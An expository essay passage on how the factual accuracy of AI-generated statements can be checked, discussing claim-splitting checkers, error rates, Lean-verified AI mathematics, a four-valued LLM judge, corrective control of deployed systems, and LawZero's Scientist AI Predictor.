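A careless split turns the second sentence into "Riga will sink if it is ever finished". The original is true if there is such a legend, but the new claim is about what will happen to the city. *TriQua* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping qualifiers attached to the basic fact they modify. It also tests whether the original text entails the claims, which would catch the one about sinking. But an entailment test doesn't detect the loss of a connection between claims. If the model had written "Riga is shrinking because people are moving to Tallinn", the split might produce "Riga is shrinking" and "People are moving to Tallinn". The original entails both, but both could be true even if Riga were shrinking for another reason. *ElementCheck* cites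 two studies in which how a text was split affected the later verdicts.

The next step deliberately rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. In "It is bigger than Tallinn", "it" refers to Riga, but the subject of the previous sentence is the market. A program that picks the nearest subject produces "Riga's central market is bigger than Tallinn", which is false. *TriQua* lists other expressions that need rewriting, such as relative times and places and comparative terms. The original sentence doesn't specify whether "bigger" refers to area or population, so a program that adds "by population" gives the claim a more definite truth condition than the model's sentence had.

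Retrieval keeps a claim's wording but can compare the claim with the wrong facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes three ways this happens. The index may be out of date, a passage may break off partway through the relevant record, or the search may return a passage that resembles the claim in wording but not in content. For example, a page about Riga in Monroe County would make "Riga is bigger than Tallinn" look false.

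The judge then checks only whether the evidence supports the claim, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the evidence will pass. If the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", the claim "The market opened in 1930" is labeled "not supported" both when a page gives another year and when no page mentions the opening.

Finally, suppose the paragraph yields six claims and the judge rejects only the one about the market being bigger than Tallinn. One common score, the share of claims accepted, is then 5/6, or 0.83. This is not a degree of truth, because someone who asserts the whole paragraph has said something false if any of its claims is false. The score also counts a mistake about the capital the same as one about the hangars, and a model could raise it by adding obvious truths. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score can also be too low, since a program that extracts everything,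 including examples and hypothetical cases, may penalise a model for sentences that were not presented as facts.

### How often is an accepted claim false?

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's claims are true, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 855 true and 20 false ones. The share of accepted claims that are false is therefore

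20 / (855 + 20) ≈ 2.3 per cent

The checker has removed most of the errors, but it also rejects 45 true claims along with 80 false ones, so more than a third of its rejections are wrong. The chance of at least one error also grows with the length of the answer. If the errors are independent, ten accepted claims are all true only 79 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on how accurate the model is. If only half of its claims were true, the same checker would accept 475 true claims and 100 false ones, so 17 per cent of the accepted claims would be false.

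Real checkers can be much worse than this one. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to judge answers to hard factual questions from two sets, GPQA and SimpleQA. Half of the 400 answers in each set were right, so random guessing would score about 0.5 on macro F1, which averages performance on the right and wrong answers. The three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 0.63 on GPQA and 0.66 on SimpleQA, and the three smaller ones averaged 0.56 and 0.57. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and had to judge from memory, so newer models that can search for evidence would presumably do better.

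A judge that scores 0.66 and errs equally often in both directions accepts 66 per cent of true claims and 34 per cent of false ones. Applied to a text in which 90 per cent of the claims are true, it would accept about 63 per cent of them, and over 5 per cent of those would be false. The checker in the first example would accept 87.5 per cent of the same text. A published score for a model's factual accuracy therefore depends on the checker as well as on the model. If r is the share of claims accepted, a the share of true claims that the checker accepts and b the share of false ones, the actual share of true claims is

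(r − b) / (a − b)

For the first checker this gives (0.875 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.9, the correct value. The correction requires measuring a and b on similar texts whose truth values people have already established.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a program can check the proof itself, which is much better than searching for supporting passages. If someone translates a theorem and its proof into a formal language, such as the widely used Lean, a proof checker can test every step. The aim is to establish whether the conclusion follows from the premises and rules (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026).

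A formal statement has the exactly specified structure that Tarski required, so its truth condition is clear. It is harder to establish that this is also the truth condition of the sentence it translates. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, so that division always has a result. "For some number x, 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but its word-for-word translation into Lean can be proved by taking x = 0. The proof checker is correct to accept this proof, because the formal statement is true, but the statement doesn't mean the same thing as the English sentence. A translation can also add premises that the original theorem didn't have. If the added premises contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof checker will accept it.

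The best-known recent case is a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had been formalised.

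A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument, along with a construction that two related manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problem, while the November report credits outside experts.

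The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the collection. This figure includes minor repairs and leaves out anything nobody had noticed by then, so it is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that Lean has not checked. A proof checker is good at catching sign errors if someone has formalised the step where the error occurs.

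A Lean proof may verify a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and included a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

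If the formal theorem means the same as the English theorem, a correct Lean proof is excellent evidence for the English theorem, even if the paper's argument is different. But every step of the written argument is also an assertion, and the Lean proof supports only the steps it shares with the paper. A mathematician who uses an intermediate result from the paper elsewhere could therefore be relying on something nobody has verified.

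Formalisation still greatly reduces what people have to check, because the machine can check the steps of the proof while they concentrate on the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians must also assess the assumptions. This takes expertise. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and one of those had a formal verification.

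For most other statements, the main problem is checking whether the assumptions are true. A proof checker can confirm that "Riga is bigger than Tallinn" follows from the two cities' population figures, but it can't check whether those figures are correct.

### A judge with four verdicts

Allen and colleagues use a language model to judge basic claims and Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment to work out the consequences of those verdicts. In the published version of their paper, they define the procedure for atomic formulas, single claims such as in(Riga, Latvia). A program asks the model whether it can verify the claim and, in a separate prompt, whether it can refute it. The program repeats each question several times, takes the majority answer and stores it, so that the verdict can't change halfway through a proof.

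Each answer is t for yes or f for no. The definition also has a third value for answers that are missing or unusable, which makes nine possible pairs, but none of the judges' results in the experiments had that value. That leaves four:

| Can verify | Can refute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| t | f | Verified |
| f | t | Refuted |
| t | t | Both (a "glut") |
| f | f | Neither (a "gap") |

Asking separately whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted is useful because failing to verify a claim is different from refuting it. In one example, the judge neither verified nor refuted the claim that America was discovered in 1492, which left a truth-value gap. It did not verify the claim because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had been there earlier, and it did not refute it because the date is right from the viewpoint of European history.

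The clauses for combining verdicts resemble Tarski's but use two values, one for whether a statement is verified and one for whether it is refuted. If A has the pair ⟨u, v⟩, "not A" has ⟨v, u⟩, since whatever refutes A verifies its negation. "A and B" is verified if both parts are, and refuted if at least one part is. For example, if "Valium is a sedative" has ⟨t, f⟩ and "Valium is nonaddictive" has ⟨f, t⟩, their conjunction has ⟨f, t⟩.

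Classical logic doesn't work with a judge that contradicts itself, because any statement B follows from A and "not A" together. A implies "A or B", and since A is false, B must be true. A logic that blocks this inference is called paraconsistent. Suppose A has the value ⟨t, t⟩ (both verified and refuted) and B has ⟨f, f⟩ (neither). Then A and "not A" both count as verified but B does not, so B does not follow from them.

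Allen and colleagues prove that the system is sound. If its rules derive a conclusion from some premises, every assignment of verdicts that verifies the premises also verifies the conclusion. They also prove the converse, completeness, meaning that the rules can reproduce every inference that is valid in this sense. The proof of soundness is short because once the program has stored the verdicts, they form an ordinary interpretation of the logic, and earlier work had already proved the rules sound for all such interpretations.

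The theorem therefore holds however bad the judge is, even if it tosses a coin for each new claim, as long as the program stores the results. Soundness ensures only that the rules never lead from verified premises to an unverified conclusion, so the verified premises may still be false. If the judge learned its geography from the faulty atlas, it will verify "Riga is in Estonia", and sound reasoning will then produce further falsehoods. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this in an extended version of the paper, adding that the result is no worse than reasoning from any other collection of facts that contains errors. Unlike a glut or a gap, however, a confident wrong verdict doesn't warn the user that a conclusion is doubtful.

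The system was tested on a small medical knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, with some false rules included deliberately. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. Since Valium is a benzodiazepine, the system derived that Valium is not addictive. The judge, GPT-4o, refuted this, and the system recorded a conflict. It derived 712 statements in total and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive. It also found two gaps, one of which was whether aspirin, which protects some patients but makes others bleed, is safe for the heart. The system could continue reasoning despite the conflicts.

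This shows the method can find mistakes that logic alone would miss, because the false rules did not contradict anything else in the knowledge base. But these mistakes conflict with well-known medicine, so a judge that had read about the drugs was likely to notice them. The test didn't measure how many mistakes about less familiar facts the system would overlook.

Allen and colleagues also compared the two-question method with simply asking whether an answer was true. Excluding gluts and gaps, the two-question method raised the larger models' average score from 0.63 to 0.70 on GPQA and from 0.66 to 0.74 on SimpleQA. But the judges abstained on about 41 per cent of the answers, and the method took roughly twice as long or more. It may still be worthwhile in medicine, where a person can review the undecided cases.

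Like the fuzzy values of Logic Tensor Networks, the four verdicts are closer to evidence than to truth values. On SimpleQA, the GPT models returned gluts (claims both verified and refuted) for 59 per cent of the claims on average, and almost never returned gaps (claims neither verified nor refuted). The Claude models returned gluts for about 20 per cent and gaps for about 30 per cent. The facts were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the models acting as judges.

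The judge also has to identify what the formula is about. Allen and colleagues note that "mercury" could mean the metal, the planet or the Roman god, and a judge that picks the wrong meaning evaluates a different claim. They recommend transparent names, because a judge that can assess claims about Valium can't do so if the formula calls the drug "compound7". In effect, this leaves part of the interpretation to English, with all its ambiguities.

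### Being about the facts and being corrected by them

A deployed model often comes with search tools, checkers or human reviewers. Reynolds uses the term "arrangement" for the model and all such aids active for a given task, and distinguishes three achievements that discussions of "grounding" tend to treat as one.

The output "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth condition whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports.

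An output is answerable to the facts, in Reynolds's sense, to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. The instrument's number is strongly answerable, because a different sample would have given a different reading and testing the instrument could expose a fault. The model's number is weakly answerable at best. A model can inherit some answerability from its training text if people had corrected that text against the facts and the effects of their corrections survived training. But after training, a new fact can affect the answer only through a current connection, such as a search.

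Corrective control is more demanding, since the arrangement must be able to detect and repair a fresh error. Suppose Riga's central market closes tonight and someone asks tomorrow when it opens. Reynolds's five requirements then amount to the following:

1. News of the closure reaches the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can register that the news conflicts with its answer.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the mistake in the answer.
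4. The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The arrangement can change the answer in time.

Correction fails if even one requirement is missing. In Reynolds's example, a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the alert, so the error isn't corrected.

OpenAI's release of manuscripts fits this description fairly well. Somebody found the sign error, traced it to one argument and identified two other manuscripts that depended on that argument. OpenAI then withdrew all three. The system that had corrective control included people and a public repository. Withdrawing a manuscript doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could make the same mistake in its next proof.

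Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model should help only with tasks that need what it supplies.

| Addition | Where it should help | Where problems should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a new observation or measurement |
| Tools | Calculations, code and measurements, if the model calls the right tool and uses the result | Wrong choice of tool, stale data, tests that don't cover the real goal |
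| Self-consistency | Answers that suffer from inconsistent reasoning | Facts that never reached the model |

Self-consistency means sampling several answers and choosing the one on which they converge, but wrong answers can agree too.

To test the predictions, Reynolds proposes giving a model two sets of medical questions. The answers to one set are in published guidelines, while the other set requires a current measurement from a particular patient. Retrieval should mainly improve answers to the first set, and a measuring tool should mainly improve answers to the second. If retrieval alone improved both about equally, that would be evidence against the distinction between the two kinds of support.

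Reynolds's paper is a single-author preprint and reports no test of these predictions on real systems. It uses simulated data only to check the proposed analysis. Reynolds also admits that a simpler theory, on which a model does better when it has the relevant information, predicts the same result in the medical test, so that result would not favor Reynolds's theory over the simpler one. The extra distinctions would be justified only if they predicted results for new combinations of tasks and tools better than the simpler theory, or helped engineers choose what to add.

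Reynolds proposes testing the requirement that a check be independent by comparing two checkers with the same accuracy and the same information, one related to the model that wrote the answer and one developed separately. The important measure is how often each checker accepts the model's wrong answers. A checker that shares the model's training could well accept more of them. In the example with 1,000 claims, the checker accepted 20 of the 100 false ones. If it had learned from the same faulty sources as the model and accepted 80 false claims instead, 8.6 per cent of the accepted claims would be false, compared with 10 per cent before any checking.

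## Can a model be built so that its statements have defined truth conditions?

A checker that learned from the same faulty sources as a model will miss many of the model's mistakes. An alternative to checking a model's assertions is to build a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

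*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of the Predictor, the central component of its framework, and specifies what each of the Predictor's numbers is the probability of. It also proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare at every level of training loss and training doesn't strongly favour them.

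### Worlds made of statements

The design starts with a vast collection of statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Each statement names a statement-variable, which has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A valid statement must describe a determinate property of the world. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid even though nobody knows its truth value yet. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid, but adding context can make them valid, as in "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'"

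A possible world ω gives every variable a value, and ω ⊨ x means that x is true in ω. Each single statement has its own variable, so "Riga is in Latvia" is true in ω if and only if ω gives the variable with that name the value 1. "Not" and "and" work as they do in Tarski's definition. A statement's truth condition is the set of worlds in which it is true.

This keeps only part of Tarski's method. The formal language has no clauses for names, predicates or "every", so "Riga is in Latvia" has no parts. The statements "Riga is in Latvia", "Everything in Latvia is in Europe" and "Riga is in Europe" have eight combinations of truth values. The definition of a world allows all eight, including the impossible one in which the first two are true and the third is false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't build in logical constraints, so the Predictor has to learn from data that such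 worlds are impossible.

A world in this sense is also just a long list of statements with their truth values. In the world of two cities and two countries, the pair (Riga, Latvia) contained a city and a country. Here there is only the string "Riga is in Latvia" and the number 1, which are connected to the city only because we stipulate that 1 means that what the statement asserts is true. Field complained that Tarski merely listed what each name denotes, and one could similarly complain that this approach merely lists the truth value of each sentence.

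### Separating reports from facts

Human writing contains many false and contradictory claims, so a system can't treat all of it as true. Before training, a process called epistemic contextualization therefore turns every source into records of two kinds:

- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source, the venue and the date.

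Most text is converted into communication acts, which record that someone made a claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is only that the list contained this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

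A Predictor trained only on these records might learn what people say but not whether they are right. The design therefore constrains the Explainer, a component that proposes hidden variables that could account for a record. When the record is a communication act that asserts X, one of these variables must be whether X is true. The Predictor then estimates the probability that X is true.

Suppose X is "Riga's central market opened in 1930", with a prior probability of 0.5. Two guidebooks work independently, and each states X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Before we open either of them, the possible worlds have these probabilities:

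| X | Guidebooks that state X | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | Both | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| True | Only one | 0.16 |
| True | Neither | 0.02 |
| False | Both | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 |
| False | Only one | 0.21 |
| False | Neither | 0.245 |

When we find that both guidebooks state X, only the worlds in the first and fourth rows remain. The probability of X is now 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.045), or about 0.88.

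If the second guidebook copied the first, it adds no evidence about X. The probability that both state X is then 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the probability that X is true is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. This is the same as with the first guidebook alone, and more copies wouldn't change it.

The Predictor's data may not show whether anyone copied, so it has to assign probabilities to different causal models, which specify which variables depend on which. In one model, the second guidebook's statement depends on when the market opened, and in the other it depends on the first guidebook's statement. If both models are equally probable beforehand, the probability of X comes to 0.79, and the probability of copying rises from 0.5 to 0.60 because copying makes agreement more likely. Publication dates and other details of the source could shift these numbers further.

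Given two independent reports of X, the probability that a third independent guidebook also states X is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74. A language model that learned to imitate guidebooks would estimate something like this number. The Scientist AI design treats "X" and "the third guidebook states X" as different statements with different truth conditions, so it can give the first a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.74.

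### What the Predictor approximates

In general, the correct answer to a query about y in context x is

P_n(y given x) = P_0(y given x and D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n records, P_0 is the prior, which gives more weight to causal models with short descriptions, and P_n is the Bayesian posterior. Training adjusts the Predictor Q to reduce J(Q), which is zero if Q agrees with P_n on every query and positive otherwise. There are too many variables to calculate P_n exactly, and Bengio and colleagues leave an efficient approximation to future work.

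LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the result with the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest to the extent that it approximates P_n. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the system's own model of the world gives no other answer a higher probability. Applying their definition to a network requires knowing which of the network's states make up that model. Bengio and colleagues' definition does not require this, because the prior and the records alone determine P_n.

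An honest answer in this sense can still be badly wrong, because P_n itself may be mistaken. There may be too few records, the prior may be poor, or none of the available models may fit the world. The 0.88 in the example measures how strongly the records support X. It isn't a degree of truth, since the market either opened in 1930 or it didn't.

### Does the Predictor read the statement as we do?

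The designers may stipulate that "Riga is in Latvia" has its usual English meaning, just as a chatbot's sentence may take its truth condition from English. But the stipulation doesn't make the Predictor assign probabilities according to that meaning. For example, a Predictor might give "Riga is in Estonia" a high probability whenever most atlases place Riga there. That probability would be a good estimate of whether most atlases place Riga in Estonia, but not of whether Riga is in Estonia.

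Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor to have semantic coverage, which means that it never confidently excludes the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule that reading out, and that it represents any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. For example, "Riga is in the United States" is false of the Latvian capital and true of the town in Monroe County. If the Predictor is certain of both facts and 90 per cent confident that the statement is about the capital, it should assign the statement a probability of 0.1.

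A reader can't tell this number apart from an ordinary one-in-ten chance, and no further information about geography would change it. Since each world gives the string a single value, the framework has to treat uncertainty about what a sentence means as uncertainty about the world. This helps when the Predictor serves as a guardrail, because a dangerous reading of a request raises the estimated risk and the system can then withhold its answer. But a string whose meaning is uncertain doesn't have a single truth condition until somebody adds the missing context.

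Bengio and colleagues appeal to semantic anchoring to explain why the Predictor would learn the intended reading. The string that names a hidden variable also appears in reports as the content of people's claims. The variable has to help explain those reports, along with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions, across many authors, dates and languages. They argue that one shared reading explains all of this most simply. A variable with a deviant meaning would need a longer description, and would have to fit the records better to compensate.

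The prior makes this a matter of degree. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, a model that needs 20 more bits than a rival starts out about a millionth as probable. It can become more probable than the rival only if it assigns the records more than about a million times the probability that the rival does.

### Readings that compression can exclude

In the guidebook example, a Predictor could reverse the hidden variable, so that each guidebook states X with probability 0.3 when the variable is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0. This model makes the two reports exactly as probable as the original model did, but the variable now has a probability of 0.12 of being 1, instead of 0.88. If we had no reason to prefer either model, we would have to average them, which gives 0.5, and the reports would give us no information about the market.

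Semantic anchoring handles this case fairly well. The records also contain rain reports and rain gauge readings, which show that people usually report rain when it has rained. A model in which people's statements are mostly true about rain but mostly false about markets needs a special exception for markets. That exception makes the model longer, and nothing in the records justifies the extra length.

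It is harder to rule out that the variable stands for what people believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually come earlier in the causal chain than beliefs and reports, so one fact can explain what many people say in otherwise unconnected settings. For instance, a property of a chemical compound can explain both the papers by rival laboratories and the instrument readings. But if the only records of the market's opening are guidebooks whose writers never looked at an archive, the writers' beliefs explain those records at least as simply as the actual date does.

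The rule about hidden variables helps here by forcing the Predictor to keep a separate variable for the date. If the Predictor also works out that the authors relied on one another, it will treat their agreement as weak evidence. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the network will use this variable to represent the date, and Bengio and colleagues accept that researchers need to test empirically whether facts dominate the explanations.

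### Readings that compression cannot exclude

We can swap Riga and Tallinn throughout the interpretation and take "in" to mean in*, the relation that pairs Tallinn with Latvia and Riga with Estonia. This changes only what we take the words to stand for, so the records, the causal models and the Predictor's weights stay the same. The description therefore doesn't get longer, and compression gives no reason to reject the swap. We could still exclude it by appealing to naturalness or causal history, but both go beyond how economically the Predictor explains its records.

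The swap is fairly harmless for this design, since it leaves the truth condition of every whole statement unchanged. A probability of 0.99 for "Riga is in Latvia" is equally accurate on both interpretations. But the swap also means that semantic anchoring can't give the word "Riga" referential grounding, even if it works exactly as Bengio and colleagues hope.

Other swaps do change truth conditions. Bengio and colleagues, in their safety argument, consider rearrangements of the possible worlds that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. They prove that P_n gives a statement the same probability before and after such a rearrangement, and conclude that P_n has no preference about which of two equally probable futures comes about. The proof also applies to changes in what statements mean. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin on 1 January 2030. If we exchange "heads" and "tails"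 in every statement about that toss and its effects, the truth conditions of those statements change but all the probabilities stay the same.

So those probabilities don't determine whether "The coin lands heads" will be true if heads comes up or if tails does. We know which is right because "heads" is an English word that speakers will go on using for the same side of the coin. The Predictor may well learn from the records that people rarely change what their words mean. But that lesson is itself a statement in the same language, so an interpreter defending the odd reading could reinterpret it too, as Putnam did with "caused".

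### Which sentences count as statements?

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm for it, though much of the interpretation happens in this step. Contextualization has to determine what "it" and "here" refer to, as do the programs that split a chatbot's answer into claims. It also has to determine which sentences can be true or false.

Philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" has a truth value. The paper's solution is to record that a certain person said it, since everybody can agree that this record is true or false. But the next rule still depends on the disputed question, because the communication act should introduce a hidden variable for "Torture is wrong" if and only if that sentence has a truth value. Bengio and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to determinate statements, so whoever builds the pipeline has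 to decide whether this is one of them.

Sentences about truth cause a different problem. The formal language contains statements about the answers the Predictor will release. Bengio and colleagues construct these in levels, so that each statement concerns only answers to queries from a lower level, much as Tarski defined truth for one language inside a richer one. But the lowest level consists of ordinary sentences, which can refer to their own truth. "The sentence on the whiteboard in room 5 is false" causes no trouble unless it is itself the sentence on that whiteboard, in which case neither 1 nor 0 is a consistent value. So whether a sentence is valid may depend on facts that the pipeline doesn't have.

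Predictions that affect the events they predict look similar but are less troublesome. Suppose that when the Predictor announces a probability q that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. Only an announcement of 0.5 remains correct after people hear it. If a saboteur instead made the bank fail whenever q was below 0.5 and rescued it otherwise, no announcement would remain correct, and the design then allows the system to release the answer that comes closest. In both cases, "The bank will fail" still has an ordinary truth condition and will eventually have a truth value.

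The pipeline must also select which statements to record as fact. LawZero gives "the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" as an example of a factual statement. Suppose this statement is false because the weather station's thermometer ran slightly warm. Once the statement is in D_n, its posterior probability is 1, because conditioning on D_n removes every world in which it is false. Later evidence about the thermometer can't lower that probability unless somebody corrects the record and retrains the Predictor.

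A more cautious pipeline would record only that the station reported 55.9°F and leave the temperature itself as a hidden variable. Then the Predictor could learn that the thermometer was faulty. But recording every measurement this way would leave far fewer direct statements about the world in the data, and the approach would depend more on the argument from semantic anchoring. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors in contextualization. They suggest checking the data for suspicious records and having the system abstain more often where errors would be dangerous.

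### Criticism and evidence so far

Friedl and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem to the version of Scientist AI that LawZero's researchers described in 2025. The theorem assumes that the training procedure doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. In theory, the 2026 design doesn't meet this assumption, because J is zero for only one Predictor and so determines even its answers about hidden variables. However, nobody has the correct labels for hidden variables, so this reply to the theorem depends on whether developers can find a version of J that can be computed without those labels.

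Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question refers unambiguously to a variable that the developers and the system share. Bengio and colleagues can't assume this, because it is what their semantic anchoring argument is meant to establish. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers, so this criticism doesn't come entirely from outside.

Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons are used to compute the final answer. A rationale that doesn't support its conclusion therefore tends to make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. But the network might also have latent knowledge that no available statement expresses. For example, a Predictor built by people whose only word for the weather was "raining" might track air pressure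 accurately, but they would have no way to ask about it.

The paper reports no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental study. Researchers masked a language model's activations at one sentence of a text, or added noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify it. The study didn't test a Predictor trained on contextualized records.

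Bengio and colleagues propose tests of their semantic assumptions. Researchers could check whether a Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes a claim from a report of the claim. They could also examine subjects on which the training data contained almost only reports. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence.

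Consistency tests would catch a Predictor that confuses "Riga is in Latvia" with "Riga is in Estonia". They would be less likely to catch one that reports popular belief, because it can also give consistent answers across paraphrases and translations. To detect this second kind of Predictor, researchers could withhold measurements that contradict what most sources say, and ask the Predictor both about the facts and about what the next source will claim. A Predictor with the intended reading should often answer the two questions differently, and its answers about the facts should agree better with the withheld measurements than the sources do. This would be a fair test only if the remaining records contained enough indirect evidence to work out the right answers.
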